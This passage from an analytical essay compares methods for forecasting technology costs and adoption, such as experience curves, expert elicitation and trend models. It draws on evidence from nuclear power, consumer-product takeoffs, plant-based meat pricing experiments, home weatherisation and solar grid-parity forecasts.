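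The model gives no crossing date for nuclear electricity, because the log cost in Farmer and Lafond's series rose by 0.13 a year, with a volatility of 0.22. Random shocks could still bring the cost below a given level, with a probability of exp(−2Lv/K²), where v is now the yearly rise. On these numbers, the chance that the cost would ever halve is about 2%.

### Forecasting from time or from production

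The random walk relates cost only to time. An experience curve also uses production data, so it might be expected to forecast better. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two, along with four other laws, in hindcasts on 62 technologies. One of the four related cost to annual production alone, as a measure of economies of scale, and another was Wright's law with a one-year lag. The other two combined cumulative production with either annual production or time.

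Wright's law forecast best, with the time trend close behind. The law based on annual production did worse at short horizons, and one of the two combined laws did worse at long horizons. The other combined law, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. With records this short, an extra parameter mostly fits noise. The choice of law mattered much less than the technology being forecast, since differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws.

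Nagy and colleagues measured accuracy by the square root of the logarithmic error, which grew by about 0.025 for each additional year they forecast ahead. For example, using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, a factor of four. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, a factor of more than 25.

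*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk approach. The test heavily favored Wright's law because it assumed that the forecaster already knew future production. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster who also had to predict production would probably lose this small gain in accuracy.

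Because cumulative production grows smoothly, the two methods are hard to tell apart and the learning rate is hard to estimate. The learning rate would be easiest to estimate if production had risen and fallen sharply and cost had followed it. Forecasts from an experience curve are riskier still when production is about to speed up. If cumulative production grows twice as fast as it did in the past, the error variance from a misjudged learning rate is four times as large as it would be at the past rate.

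Forecasters must also decide which experience lowers which costs. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, finds that several defensible models can share a learning rate and still give materially different cost forecasts. The models differ over whether experience in one region lowers costs in another, whether variants of the machine share experience, and whether the stack, the supporting equipment and the construction work each follow their own learning curve. Published margins of error rarely include this uncertainty.

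### Experts against trend models

Many published crossing dates come from experts' judgement, often through a formal elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. Meng, Way and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of such forecasts with trend models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They used four models, some based on time and others on deployment, to forecast the costs of six energy technologies from various past years. They then checked both the models' and the experts' forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

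The models were more accurate than the experts. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. Their central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the climate research centre where one of the researchers works. But no forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and some of the experts' ranges contained the actual cost. The researchers caution against concluding that models would be more accurate in most other cases.

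For five of the six technologies, experts and models both gave central cost estimates that were too high. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure, which neither past data nor expert opinion had captured. One shift in energy policy could have pushed all the costs down together, so the six results are not independent tests. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts had the opposite bias and tended to predict progress that was too fast, so correcting every trend in the same direction would make some predicted dates less accurate.

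Overconfidence is a more consistent problem than pessimism. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than models did for the 2030 costs of ten technologies. Reviews of older forecasts have also found that actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, give the usual explanations, which are that people tend to be too sure of themselves, rely on whatever information comes to mind first, and change their first estimate too little when they learn more. Interviewers try to counter this by asking experts to imagine how the outcome could fall outside their range. In one pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who had no help. Wider ranges are better only if they contain the outcome more often,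 which the pilot could not yet show.

Wind power provides an unusually direct test because researchers asked experts broadly the same questions in 2015 and 2020. According to Berkeley Lab, the U.S. laboratory that ran the surveys, costs on land and at sea fell below even the low-cost case to which the experts had given a 10% probability in 2015. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that the 2020 forecasts of costs in 2050 were about half as high as those made in 2015.

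A trend model would also have predicted these costs poorly. Berkeley Lab estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35–46% over those five years, two to four times its long-term rate, and calls this a historical anomaly. The researchers who ran the surveys suggest that experts had underestimated the effects of rapid growth in turbine size and of competitive auctions, which pushed developers to cut prices.

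Energy planners still use pessimistic cost projections. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Are we too pessimistic?*, compared 40 studies published since 2020, with more than 150 scenarios for solar power, wind power and lithium-ion batteries. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to what buyers were already paying. For large solar plants, the 2050 projections ranged from $160 to $630 per kilowatt, compared with a global average of about $500 at the end of 2023.

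Nobody can check a projection for 2050 yet, and a global average is a harsh standard for a country where building is expensive. A single forecaster's revisions are clearer evidence. In 2015, the U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory projected that a large American solar plant would cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050. By 2024, it had cut that projection to $700, adjusted for inflation. It also cut its 2050 projections for onshore wind from $2,200 to $1,200 and for offshore wind from $5,900 to about $3,300. If its errors were random, it would have revised some of these projections upward.

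Much of the pessimism comes from ordinary modelling choices. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found that some studies started from old prices. The International Energy Agency, for example, applied a reasonable 16% learning rate to 2015 battery costs, so its later projections were too high. Others used low learning rates, and many assumed that the decline in costs would flatten after about 2030. Only a handful of the 40 studies explained how they made their forecasts.

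Experts may also find a dramatic forecast embarrassing. Ajay Gambhir, who led the review of forecasting methods, told Quartz that experts who predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years risk "getting laughed out of the room", even though solar power's costs had fallen that much. He added that shortages of materials could still limit how far prices fall.

Home solar systems are an exception to the pattern. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found that the average cost of rooftop solar electricity was still above the highest of the projections they had collected, which ranged from about 8 to 19 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2024. The trend forecast by Nagy and colleagues, 6 cents by 2020, was much too low as well. Module prices fell as fast as anyone had hoped, but a home system also requires sales, permits and installation, which are especially expensive in the United States.

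### Small units and large plants

Nuclear power has the worst record of underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Gambhir and colleagues compared three sets of forecasts starting around 2012 with estimates of what a new plant would cost to build, excluding interest. The forecasts came from an expert elicitation, an engineering assessment that drew on experts, and learning-rate projections. The actual cost rose faster than in any of the forecasts.

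The reasons collected from other studies for why nuclear power did not get cheaper are mostly about how companies build the plants. Reactors grew larger and more complicated, and builders did not settle on a standard design. Ownership was split among many companies. Later, as orders dwindled, the industry lost suppliers and skilled workers, so each new project had less experience to draw on. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have in recent decades, but deployment alone did not bring its costs down.

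Small products made in large numbers are easier to improve. A factory can change one step in making a solar cell, see within weeks whether the cells are cheaper or better, and repeat the improvement millions of times. In the data used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, cumulative production of solar modules doubled roughly every two years. A company that builds one reactor in a decade waits years to learn whether a change worked, and by then the regulations, the site and the contractors may all be different. Gambhir and colleagues cite several studies that support this explanation. One found lower learning rates for technologies with larger units, and another found higher learning rates for technologies with simple designs, or designs suited to mass production, than for complex, customised ones.

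This explains why costs diverge, but forecasters could in principle have allowed for it. Their errors suggest that they expected too little difference between the two kinds of technology. Meng and colleagues found some support for this when they compared forecasts for 2030. The trend models predicted lower costs than the experts did for the more modular technologies, and higher costs for the less modular ones. If experts' forecasts for every technology lean towards a moderate rate of decline, they will be too pessimistic about solar modules and too optimistic about reactors. Estimates for large plants are also biased low, because they usually start from a design that nobody has built, and problems found during construction nearly always add to the cost.

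Offshore wind is an exception to the simple rule about size. It involves huge structures and difficult work at sea, but its cost fell faster between 2014 and 2020 than any of the three methods Gambhir and colleagues checked had predicted. This may partly be because a wind farm consists of many similar factory-built turbines, which gives developers some of the benefits of repetition. Developers also had guaranteed prices and steady government support in several countries around the North Sea. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found that more recent projections for offshore wind were roughly in line with actual costs, which have remained volatile because the market is small and supply chains have bottlenecks.

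Later researchers have tried to forecast costs from design complexity. This method helps most with a new technology that has too little history for an experience curve. Researchers ask experts how complex each component is and how much it must be customised for each site, rather than what the technology will cost. They then project the cost from the range of learning rates that past technologies of the same type achieved. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* applies the method to geothermal plants and argues that experts judge such characteristics reliably even though they predict costs badly.

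The evidence for the method so far comes from a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, which applied it to concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar photovoltaics. The projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. That is encouraging, but wide ranges overlap easily, and researchers already knew how these technologies had turned out when they chose the categories. All three had also become cheaper. A harder test would apply the method to a technology like nuclear power, using only what experts knew before its costs began to rise.

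## What sales data and choice experiments show about price points

Marketing researchers have tested the adoption claim against the sales histories of dozens of products. Others have tested it more directly by offering buyers a new product at the same price as the old one, or for free.

### Takeoffs near round-number prices

*Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) was the first study of takeoff, the year in which sales of a new product first jump. It covered 31 kinds of household durables. According to *Take-off Disruption*, a set of lecture notes, 11 were products that diffusion researchers usually study and ten were recent introductions. Golder and Tellis added the other ten during the paper's review.

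Sales rose by more than 400% on average at takeoff. The researchers defined takeoff as the first year in which a product's sales growth exceeded a threshold curve. They used the same curve for all products, and it required a larger percentage increase when sales were small. A product that goes from 1,000 units to 3,000 has tripled its sales without reaching many households, while a rise from 500,000 to 900,000 could be the start of a mass market. The rule identified the takeoff correctly in over 90% of the categories.

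On average, the 16 products launched after the Second World War took off six years after launch, when their price had fallen to 63% of the launch price and 1.7% of households had bought one. Products launched before the war took 18 years.

Many products took off near $1,000, $500 or $100, but there are several reasons to doubt that this supports price lines. The prices are nominal, and $500 in 1950 bought about as much as $2,700 in 1990, so the same line could apply across those decades only if buyers responded to the round number itself. If takeoff prices were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $50 to $1,500, about 36% would also be within 20% of one of the three lines by chance. Retailers favour prices at or just below round numbers, so prices would cluster there to some extent even in years without a takeoff.

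Golder and Tellis also fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product takes off in a given year if it has not done so already:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β·z(t))

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance of takeoff t years after launch, z(t) is a list of the product's characteristics in that year, and β gives the weight of each. The main characteristics were price, year of introduction and market penetration. Suppose the baseline chance is 10% a year and a price cut raises the chance by half, to 15%. The chance that the product has not taken off after five years then drops from 59% to 44%.

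The model fitted well, and price and penetration correlated strongly with takeoff. In the model, each fall in price raises the chance of takeoff a little more, with no threshold, so the good fit is evidence that price matters but not that takeoff depends on reaching $500.

The model's average error was 1.9 years when it forecast takeoff at launch and 1.2 years when it forecast one year ahead. Forecasts with errors of this size are useful when products take an average of six years to take off, but much less useful to a manager deciding whether to expand a factory next year. The figures come only from products that eventually took off.

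Golder and Tellis acknowledged that their explanatory variables were endogenous, meaning that sales prospects could affect them as well as the reverse. For example, firms may cut prices because they expect demand to surge. Time is another problem, because the prices of most new products fall year after year whatever buyers do. strategy+business's *New Concerns about the Pricing of New Products* summarises a 2012 study of seven consumer electronics products in the United States and seven European countries, in which products took off at an average of 52% of their launch price. But their prices had fallen to about half the launch price after three or four years, so a product that took off in its fourth year for any reason would have done so at roughly that price.

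The electronics study also gives better evidence that price matters, because it used prices for each two-month period and could detect departures from the trend. Sudden price swings made takeoff less likely, especially in countries such as Spain and France, where consumers are warier of products they are unsure about.

A single threshold price is unlikely to hold for the whole world. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008) compared 16 products across 31 countries and found that takeoff came fastest in Japan and Norway. Both wealth and culture affected the timing. The effect of wealth fits the threshold model, since richer households can pay more, but it means each country has its own threshold price.

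### New firms or lower prices

Agarwal and Bayus proposed a different cause of takeoff in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002). The first versions of a new product are usually primitive, and they argued that sales jump when new firms enter the market and improve the product. In data on 30 consumer and industrial products, they found that entry explained the timing of takeoff better than falling prices did. In the working-paper version, they also reported no evidence that entry worked by lowering prices.

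"Price itself is unimportant in causing sales in the market to take off," Agarwal told MIT Sloan Management Review. The magazine's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* contrasts their result with the belief that consumer electronics take off at $500. In every market they studied, the number of firms rose before sales did. Sales of turbojet engines took off even while their price was rising, because the engines were getting so much better.

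Price and entry also affect each other, which neither study had modelled. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) estimated both effects together for 30 products launched in the United States between 1849 and 1984. New firms pushed prices down. Prices fell about 4 percentage points a year faster where new entrants made up an extra 10 percentage points of all firms each year. Falling prices in turn discouraged other firms from entering, because they were a sign of thin profits.

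Once the researchers allowed for this feedback, price had no clear direct effect on the timing of takeoff. In their simplest model, prices that fell 10 percentage points a year faster raised the yearly chance of takeoff by about 12%, but the standard error was more than twice the estimate. An extra 10 percentage points of new entrants, however, made takeoff in a given year nearly five times as likely. When the researchers traced price's indirect effect through entry, faster price cuts were associated with later takeoffs.

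Bayus and colleagues also checked whether prices followed an experience curve. Prices were unrelated to sales volume before takeoff and fell with cumulative sales only afterwards. This counts against the idea that early sales lower the price until the market takes off by itself. But sales before takeoff are small, so a real learning effect would be hard to detect.

Entry may predict takeoff without causing it, because firms may enter a market when they can tell that it is about to grow. Bayus and colleagues tried to address this by using growth in patents to isolate the entry that came from technical opportunity. But patents may also reflect better products, which would raise sales even if no new firms entered. They had no direct measure of quality, and 30 markets are too few to separate so many causes that move together.

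The personal computer fits either account. Its price fell by about 20% a year from 1974 to 1982, and the number of makers kept growing while sales were still low. In 1982 sales rose 291%, to more than 3 million machines. By then the price was about a sixth of its 1974 level, the machines were far better, and buyers could choose from many more makers.

### The products that are missing

All these studies include only products that succeeded, so they can estimate how far prices had fallen when successful products took off, but not how often a product takes off once its price has fallen that far. If 100 products drop below $500 and 20 of them take off, a sample of successes contains only those 20, all of which took off below $500. A forecaster who relied on that sample would think that falling below $500 makes a product take off, although 80% of the products that fell below it did not.

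Bayus and colleagues argue that this problem is smaller than it seems, because their sample includes products that looked like failures for decades. The electric vacuum cleaner went on sale in 1911 and took off 23 years later, so a researcher compiling the list in 1925 would have left it out. They also ran a standard statistical correction for selection, which did not change their conclusions. But the correction only compared quicker successes with slower ones, so it could not show how prices behaved in markets that never grew.

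Price experiments avoid this gap because the researcher chooses the price, and people who refuse the product are counted too.

### Plant-based meat at the price of meat

Advocates of plant-based meat argue that most people would switch to it if it matched animal meat on price, taste and convenience. Jacob Peacock collected the evidence in Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023). In most of the experiments, researchers asked people to imagine choosing from a menu, then estimated how many would pick each item if prices were equal.

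| People asked | Choice at equal prices | Share choosing the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. consumers | Beef burger, two plant-based burgers or one of cultivated meat, grown from animal cells | 19%, or 27% after reading about the products |
| Canadian consumers | Beef burger or plant-based burger | 25% |
| U.S. grocery shoppers | Beef burger or Beyond Meat burger | 22% of those who would buy either |
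| Swedish hamburger eaters | Beef burger or plant-based burger | 11% |
| Meat eaters in 27 countries | "Real meat" or plant-based alternatives | 41% |

The 27-country survey is the outlier. Its respondents had to assume equal taste and nutrition as well as equal price, answered after questions with an environmental theme, and could not decline both options. In Sweden, 45% of them preferred the plant-based option, about four times the share in the Swedish menu experiment. Even so, a majority preferred the plant-based option in only seven of the 27 countries.

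Participants in the Canadian experiment were told that all the burgers tasted the same, but only 8% believed it. The experiment is therefore a fair test of price parity but a weaker test of the full claim, which also requires equal taste. The results still matter to forecasters because real buyers have the same doubts.

People also tend to say they will eat more virtuously than they do. In one comparison that Rethink Priorities cites, 59% of the meals people chose hypothetically were meat-free, against 36% of the meals actually sold. Restaurant sales have been in line with the lower survey results or below them. Plant-based hot dogs made up about 8% of IKEA's hot dog sales worldwide in 2019, although they cost no more than the meat version. The Impossible Burger, a plant-based patty that imitates beef, reached about 15% of burger sales at a sample of Burger King restaurants, where it cost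 slightly more than beef. At the chain Umami Burger, it reached about 20% in its first six weeks. Some of these sales came from curiosity. In one group of Burger King restaurants, daily sales of the Impossible Burger fell from 30 to 20 per restaurant within weeks of the launch.

### What happens on either side of parity

Experiments at a single price cannot show whether sales jump when a product reaches price parity. Jahn, Guhl and Erhard (2024) varied the price in *Substitution patterns and price response for plant-based meat alternatives*. They asked 1,123 Americans to imagine ordering lunch from a menu with a beef burger, a plant-based burger that imitates beef, a veggie burger and a falafel burger. The standard price was $10, but for most participants one of the four cost $7.50 or $12.50.

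The researchers estimated that if all the burgers cost $10, 74% of people would choose beef and 21% would choose one of the three alternatives. If the alternatives cost $5 and beef stayed at $10, beef would still lead, 57% to 38%. When the alternatives cost more than beef, their share was a little below 20%. Demand for the alternatives rose gradually as their price fell, with no jump at parity.

The estimates are smooth partly because Jahn and colleagues used logit models, in which the share choosing an option changes gradually with its price, so they could not have shown a jump at parity even if one existed. No participant saw a $5 burger, so the half-price result is an extrapolation. The raw answers show only that people were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a burger at $7.50 than at $12.50. To detect a jump, researchers would need to test several prices just above and below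 parity and use a model that allows for one.

The experiment is more informative about the threshold price. The beef-like burger was the most sensitive to price, and a 10% cut raised its sales by about 14%. Sales of the veggie and falafel burgers rose by a smaller percentage than their prices fell. Men switched much more readily than women as the alternatives became cheaper. If a product counts as having replaced its rival only when half of all buyers have switched, the price would have to be less than half that of beef.

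Biesbroek, Klockenbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for Meat and Meat Alternatives in Different Meal Scenarios*, give a less pessimistic estimate. They asked 272 Dutch adults to choose between meat, a meat replacer and legumes for two kinds of dinner. Their model implies that, with price, health score and the other labelled attributes equal, participants would choose meat for a pasta meal about 50% of the time, the replacer 30% and legumes 20%. The replacer would have to cost about €1.10 less than meat to be as popular, in an experiment where prices ranged from €0.99 to €2.99. All the participants had eaten meat replacers in the previous three months, so the typical Dutch shopper would probably want a bigger discount.

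Shops have begun to test price parity with real customers. In Germany, the supermarket chain Lidl matched the prices of its own-brand vegan products to those of comparable animal products. According to *Lidl expects higher prices*, a trade-press report, the number of vegan items sold rose by more than 30% in the following six months. But Lidl also moved the products next to their animal counterparts, and Rethink Priorities describes a study of 108 grocery stores in which that move alone increased plant-based sales without reducing meat sales. Growth of 30% from a small base is also far below Golder and Tellis's standard for a takeoff.

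A larger test is due soon in Britain. Protein Production Technology's *UK retail plant-based protein sales could double by 2040, Systemiq report finds* (2026) reports a forecast that meat analogues will reach price parity with processed meat by 2028. The forecast also has plant-based proteins growing from 14% of UK retail protein sales in 2025 to 29% by 2040, but only in a high-ambition scenario. The parity date will be easy to check, but the adoption forecast will be harder because Systemiq's *Taking Root* (2026) also covers tofu, tempeh and legumes, so the total could rise without many people switching to meat analogues.

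### Sales of the new product and sales of the old one

Even a large share for the new product doesn't prove that it has replaced the old one. At a dining hall of the University of California, Los Angeles, students paid for the whole semester in advance, so almost every dish cost them the same. When the hall added a burrito made with Impossible's imitation beef, 26% of burrito eaters chose it. But the share choosing the vegetable burrito fell from 15% to 7%, so part of the new burrito's share came from another meatless dish.

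The effect on beef was smaller still across the whole menu. Imitation beef made up 11.4% of main dishes at the hall, but the share containing real beef fell by only 3.3 percentage points. Comparing the hall with two others that did not serve the product gives a similar fall, 3.2 points. But students could move between halls, and some may have come from elsewhere for the new dish. When Rethink Priorities combined all three halls, the share of beef dishes had fallen by 0.3 points. The university also ran an advertising campaign and put carbon labels on menus, so the product may not have caused even this small change.

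Grocery data are no more encouraging. Economists measure substitution by how much sales of one product change when the price of another changes. One study of U.S. stores found that cheaper plant-based meat reduced sales of chicken and increased sales of beef and pork, while another found the opposite. The effects were tiny in both studies. Peacock's revised review, published in *Appetite* in 2026, adds newer studies and reaches the same overall conclusion. He notes that cheaper plant-based meat, butter and milk sometimes went with higher consumption of the animal versions.

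### A price of zero

If price is the main thing keeping people from using a technology, they should use it when it is free. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, tested this in Michigan with the Weatherization Assistance Program, which insulates the homes of low-income Americans, seals leaks and replaces furnaces at no charge. The work was worth about $5,000 per home. They estimated it would save a household between $1,500 and $3,600 in energy over the life of the improvements, in today's money.

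The experiment covered more than 30,000 households that appeared to be eligible and randomly assigned about a quarter of them to receive encouragement to weatherise their homes. Field workers made almost 7,000 home visits, and the campaign also used 23,500 automated calls and over 15,000 door hangers and postcards. Field workers then made about 9,000 phone calls and 2,700 more visits to help people with the paperwork. The campaign cost about $450,000, or more than $1,000 for each home that was weatherised.

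Among households that received no encouragement, 2% applied for the free home improvements and fewer than 1% had the work done. The campaign raised these shares to 15% and almost 6%, so about 94% of encouraged households still did not get the improvements.

Households paid nothing, but applicants had to supply utility bills, proof of earnings, social security numbers and the deeds to their homes, then meet contractors and put up with building work. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that, for most households, this trouble may have outweighed the expected benefits. A household that believed the savings estimates and still refused would have to value avoiding the trouble at $1,500 or more, which is possible but high. Some people may have distrusted the offer, and field workers never spoke to about a third of the encouraged households.

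Refusal also explains only part of the gap. About 60% of the encouraged households that applied did not get the work done, and the rate was similar among applicants in the other group. Agencies screened applicants for eligibility and gave priority to groups such as the elderly and families with children. The 15% who applied are therefore a better measure of demand at a price of zero than the 6% who received a retrofit, although the 15% figure depends on an unusually expensive campaign.

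The Michigan result and the takeoff studies seem hard to reconcile because they use very different thresholds for adoption. In the takeoff studies, sales often surged just after the price fell by about a third, but Golder and Tellis's products took off when 1.7% of households owned one. The encouraged households in Michigan easily passed that level, as did plant-based burgers in most restaurants that sold them. A lower price can therefore be enough to start a market even if most people still don't buy the product.

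## Solar power and grid parity

Solar power offers a much larger test of the adoption claim than burgers or home insulation. Forecasters have been predicting when solar would reach grid parity for about two decades, it has since become cheaper than its rivals in much of the world, and several organisations track annual installations. But "grid parity" can refer to either of two prices, both of which change over time.

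### Levelised cost and the two parities

The formula for levelised cost, the average cost per kilowatt-hour over a system's life, is:

levelised cost = I × (α + m) / E, where α = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

Here I is the system's price per kilowatt, E is the electricity each kilowatt produces in a year, and m is the yearly maintenance cost as a share of the price. The capital recovery factor, α, is the share of the price the owner must pay each year to repay a loan at interest rate r over the system's life of L years.

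Olson, Luxembourg and colleagues (2013), in *Is Grid Parity an Indicator for PV Market Expansion in the Netherlands?*, applied this formula to Dutch homes in 2012. A typical system for a row house cost €1,980 per kilowatt and could produce about 900 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt each year. They assumed a 25-year life and annual maintenance of 1% of the price. At 6% interest, α is 0.078, so each kilowatt of capacity costs €175 a year and the electricity costs 19.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 23 cents from the grid. Solar would have cost 14.8 cents at 3% interest and 22.8 cents at 8%, just below the grid price. On a less sunny roof that produced 800 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt, solar at 8% interest would have cost 25.7 cents and missed parity.

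Retail parity compares the cost of solar power with the tariff a household pays. Wholesale parity, the stricter test, compares the cost of power from a large solar plant with the price that other power plants receive. The two thresholds are far apart because most of a household's bill does not pay for generation. *The economic inefficiency of grid parity* reports that buying and selling the electricity accounted for only 30% of the German household tariff in 2013, with taxes, levies and network charges making up the rest. A household avoids all of these charges on each kilowatt-hour it produces and uses itself, but the network costs about as much to run as before.

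Retail parity also depends on billing rules. A typical Dutch household used only 30–40% of its solar output and sent the rest to the grid. Under net metering, each kilowatt-hour it exported cancelled one that it bought, so all its output was worth 23 cents per kilowatt-hour, above the cost of 19.4 cents. If exports had earned a wholesale price of 5 cents instead, the output of a household that used 35% of it would have been worth an average of 11.3 cents, so Dutch homes would not have reached parity without net metering.

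Breyer (2011), in *PV Market Potential in the Terawatt Scale*, used a third comparison for countries such as Egypt and South Africa, where energy subsidies keep tariffs so low that solar might never match them. He compared the cost of solar power with the cost of the fuel that existing power plants burn, and called the point where the two are equal "fuel parity".

### Five forecasts and what happened

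The earliest of the five forecasts compared here came from the Solar America Initiative, a U.S. Department of Energy programme under President George W. Bush. Its goal was to make solar competitive for homes, businesses and utilities by 2015. *The economics of solar power* (Lorenz, Pinner and Seitz, 2008), by three McKinsey consultants, forecast unsubsidised retail parity in several sunny markets within three to seven years. Breyer, who worked with the solar manufacturer Q-Cells, modelled retail parity in more than 150 countries. The SunShot Initiative set its 2020 targets in 2011. *Crossing the Chasm* (Shah and Booream-Phelps, 2015), by two Deutsche Bank analysts, counted the American states where home solar would soon be cheaper than the grid.

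The U.S. Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) gives the outcomes for American costs, and CleanTechnica's *Italy, Spain, & Germany Hit Commercial Solar Grid Parity In 2013* (2014) gives those for Italy and Spain. The state count is from pv magazine's *Residential solar has passed grid parity in 20 states already*, which reports on a study by GTM Research. The world total for 2020 is an International Energy Agency estimate from late that year, reported in Colvin's *Solar power is “the new king of electricity”* (2020).

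| Forecast | Price claim | Price outcome | Deployment claim | Deployment outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar America Initiative | By 2015, 8–10 cents per kWh for homes, 6–8 for businesses, 5–7 for utilities | 16, 11 and 6 cents in 2017: about two years late for utilities, missed for the others | At least 5 GW in the U.S. by 2015 | Passed around 2012 |
| Lorenz and colleagues, 2008 | Unsubsidised retail parity by 2011–2015 in California, the U.S. Southwest, Italy, Japan and Spain | On time for businesses in Italy and Spain (2013), probably late in California | 200–400 GW worldwide by 2020 | About 770 GW |
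| Breyer, 2011 | Household parity by 2020 in over 80% of the market in Europe, the Americas and Asia | By early 2015, about 30 of some 60 countries had a region at parity | 600–1,600 GW worldwide by 2020 | About 770 GW |
| SunShot, 2011 | 6 cents per kWh for utilities by 2020 | Met in 2017 | 14% of U.S. demand by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Shah and Booream-Phelps, 2015 | Home solar at parity in 47 states by the end of 2016, with a 30% tax credit | About 20 states in early 2016 | About 47 GW in the U.S. by the end of 2016 | Reached during 2017 |

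Price forecasts were much better for large plants than for homes. In 2017 home solar still cost 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, within the 13–18 cents that the Solar America Initiative had wanted by 2010. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) attributes the high price to labour, permits, sales and grid connections, which again had not become cheap along with the panels. The 6-cent figure for large plants is a conservative test because it excludes subsidies and, as Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot's $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar* explains, assumes the average climate of Kansas City.

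The United States met the Solar America Initiative's capacity goal years early but met its price goals late. American buyers had tax credits, state mandates and net metering, so they could install solar before it was competitive.

Deutsche Bank's definition of parity also included subsidies. In the version of its forecast that reached the press in October 2014, parity would spread from ten states to all fifty, according to CleanTechnica's *Solar Grid Parity In All 50 US States By 2016* (2014). In the bank's own tables, only Hawaii would have been at parity without the federal tax credit. With falling costs, a 10% credit would bring about 36 states to parity after 2016, and a 30% credit about 47. The forecast also assumed that homes could sell their surplus power at the full retail price.

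Regulators could make that last assumption false. The GTM Research study forecast that 42 states would be at parity by 2020 if policies did not change. But its lead author, Cory Honeyman, told Utility Dive that the number could be 42 or two, depending on whether costs fell faster than regulators cut the value of solar to its owners. A forecaster who correctly predicted the cost of a rooftop system could therefore still have been wrong about as many as 40 states.

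The McKinsey consultants also thought rising natural gas prices would help solar, but American gas prices fell by about 86% from peak to trough over ten years, as Shah and Booream-Phelps noted. Retail electricity prices still rose by about 20% because utilities spent more on their networks. In the United States, cheap gas therefore pushed wholesale parity further away, while higher retail prices brought retail parity closer.

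### The International Energy Agency's solar record

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has been the most criticised solar forecaster. In 2010 it projected 294 gigawatts of solar worldwide in 2030, and the world passed that level by 2016, as the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* recounts. In 2011 Breyer complained that the agency's most progressive scenario had only 110 gigawatts in 2020, and the actual figure was seven times as high. The analyst Auke Hoekstra compared the agency's outlooks since 2002 with later events and found that it repeatedly assumed yearly installations would stop growing.

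Its cost projections were also too high. In *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020), Naam calculated that solar electricity in 2020 cost less than a quarter of what the agency had projected in 2010. It also cost less than half of what he had forecast in 2011, although he had been more optimistic than anyone else he knew of.

The agency replies that it publishes scenarios of what would happen without new policies. This is a fair defence of part of its record, because governments adopted new policies that sped up installation, but it does not explain why the agency expected solar to cost so much. Naam proposed rerunning the old models with actual prices to show how much of the error came from costs and how much from policy.

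The U.S. Energy Information Administration's early projection for solar was much more accurate than its later ones. In 1979 it projected that solar would supply 1.5% of American electricity in 2020, and solar reached that share in 2017. In 2010 it projected a share of 0.03% by 2035, but the share was already 1.3% in 2016. The agency had assumed that subsidies would expire on schedule and had not foreseen the fall in panel prices.

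Forecasters who extended the trend have also made large errors. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated a doubling about every two years. Depending on the base year, this gave 448 gigawatts for 2019 or 1,120 for 2020, while actual capacity was 633 gigawatts in 2019 and about 770 in 2020. The two projections differ by a factor of 2.5, though Colvin treated them as a success because actual capacity fell between them. In a 2023 opinion article for pv magazine, the consulting firm DR Dahlmeier Financial Risk Management projected about 14 terawatts by 2030. Reaching that would require installing more than 2 terawatts a year from 2026. The same article criticised the research firm Wood Mackenzie for expecting only 3.65 terawatts by 2030, a level the world will probably pass in 2027.

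Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts of new solar in 2026, down 14% from 634 in 2025 and the first fall in over a decade. BloombergNEF expects 556, although it forecast 649 as recently as August. For 2030 the IEA expects 632 gigawatts and BloombergNEF 658, so both foresee a market about as large as in 2025. For years the IEA forecast a flat market and was wrong each time, but this time an independent forecaster agrees with it and installations are falling.

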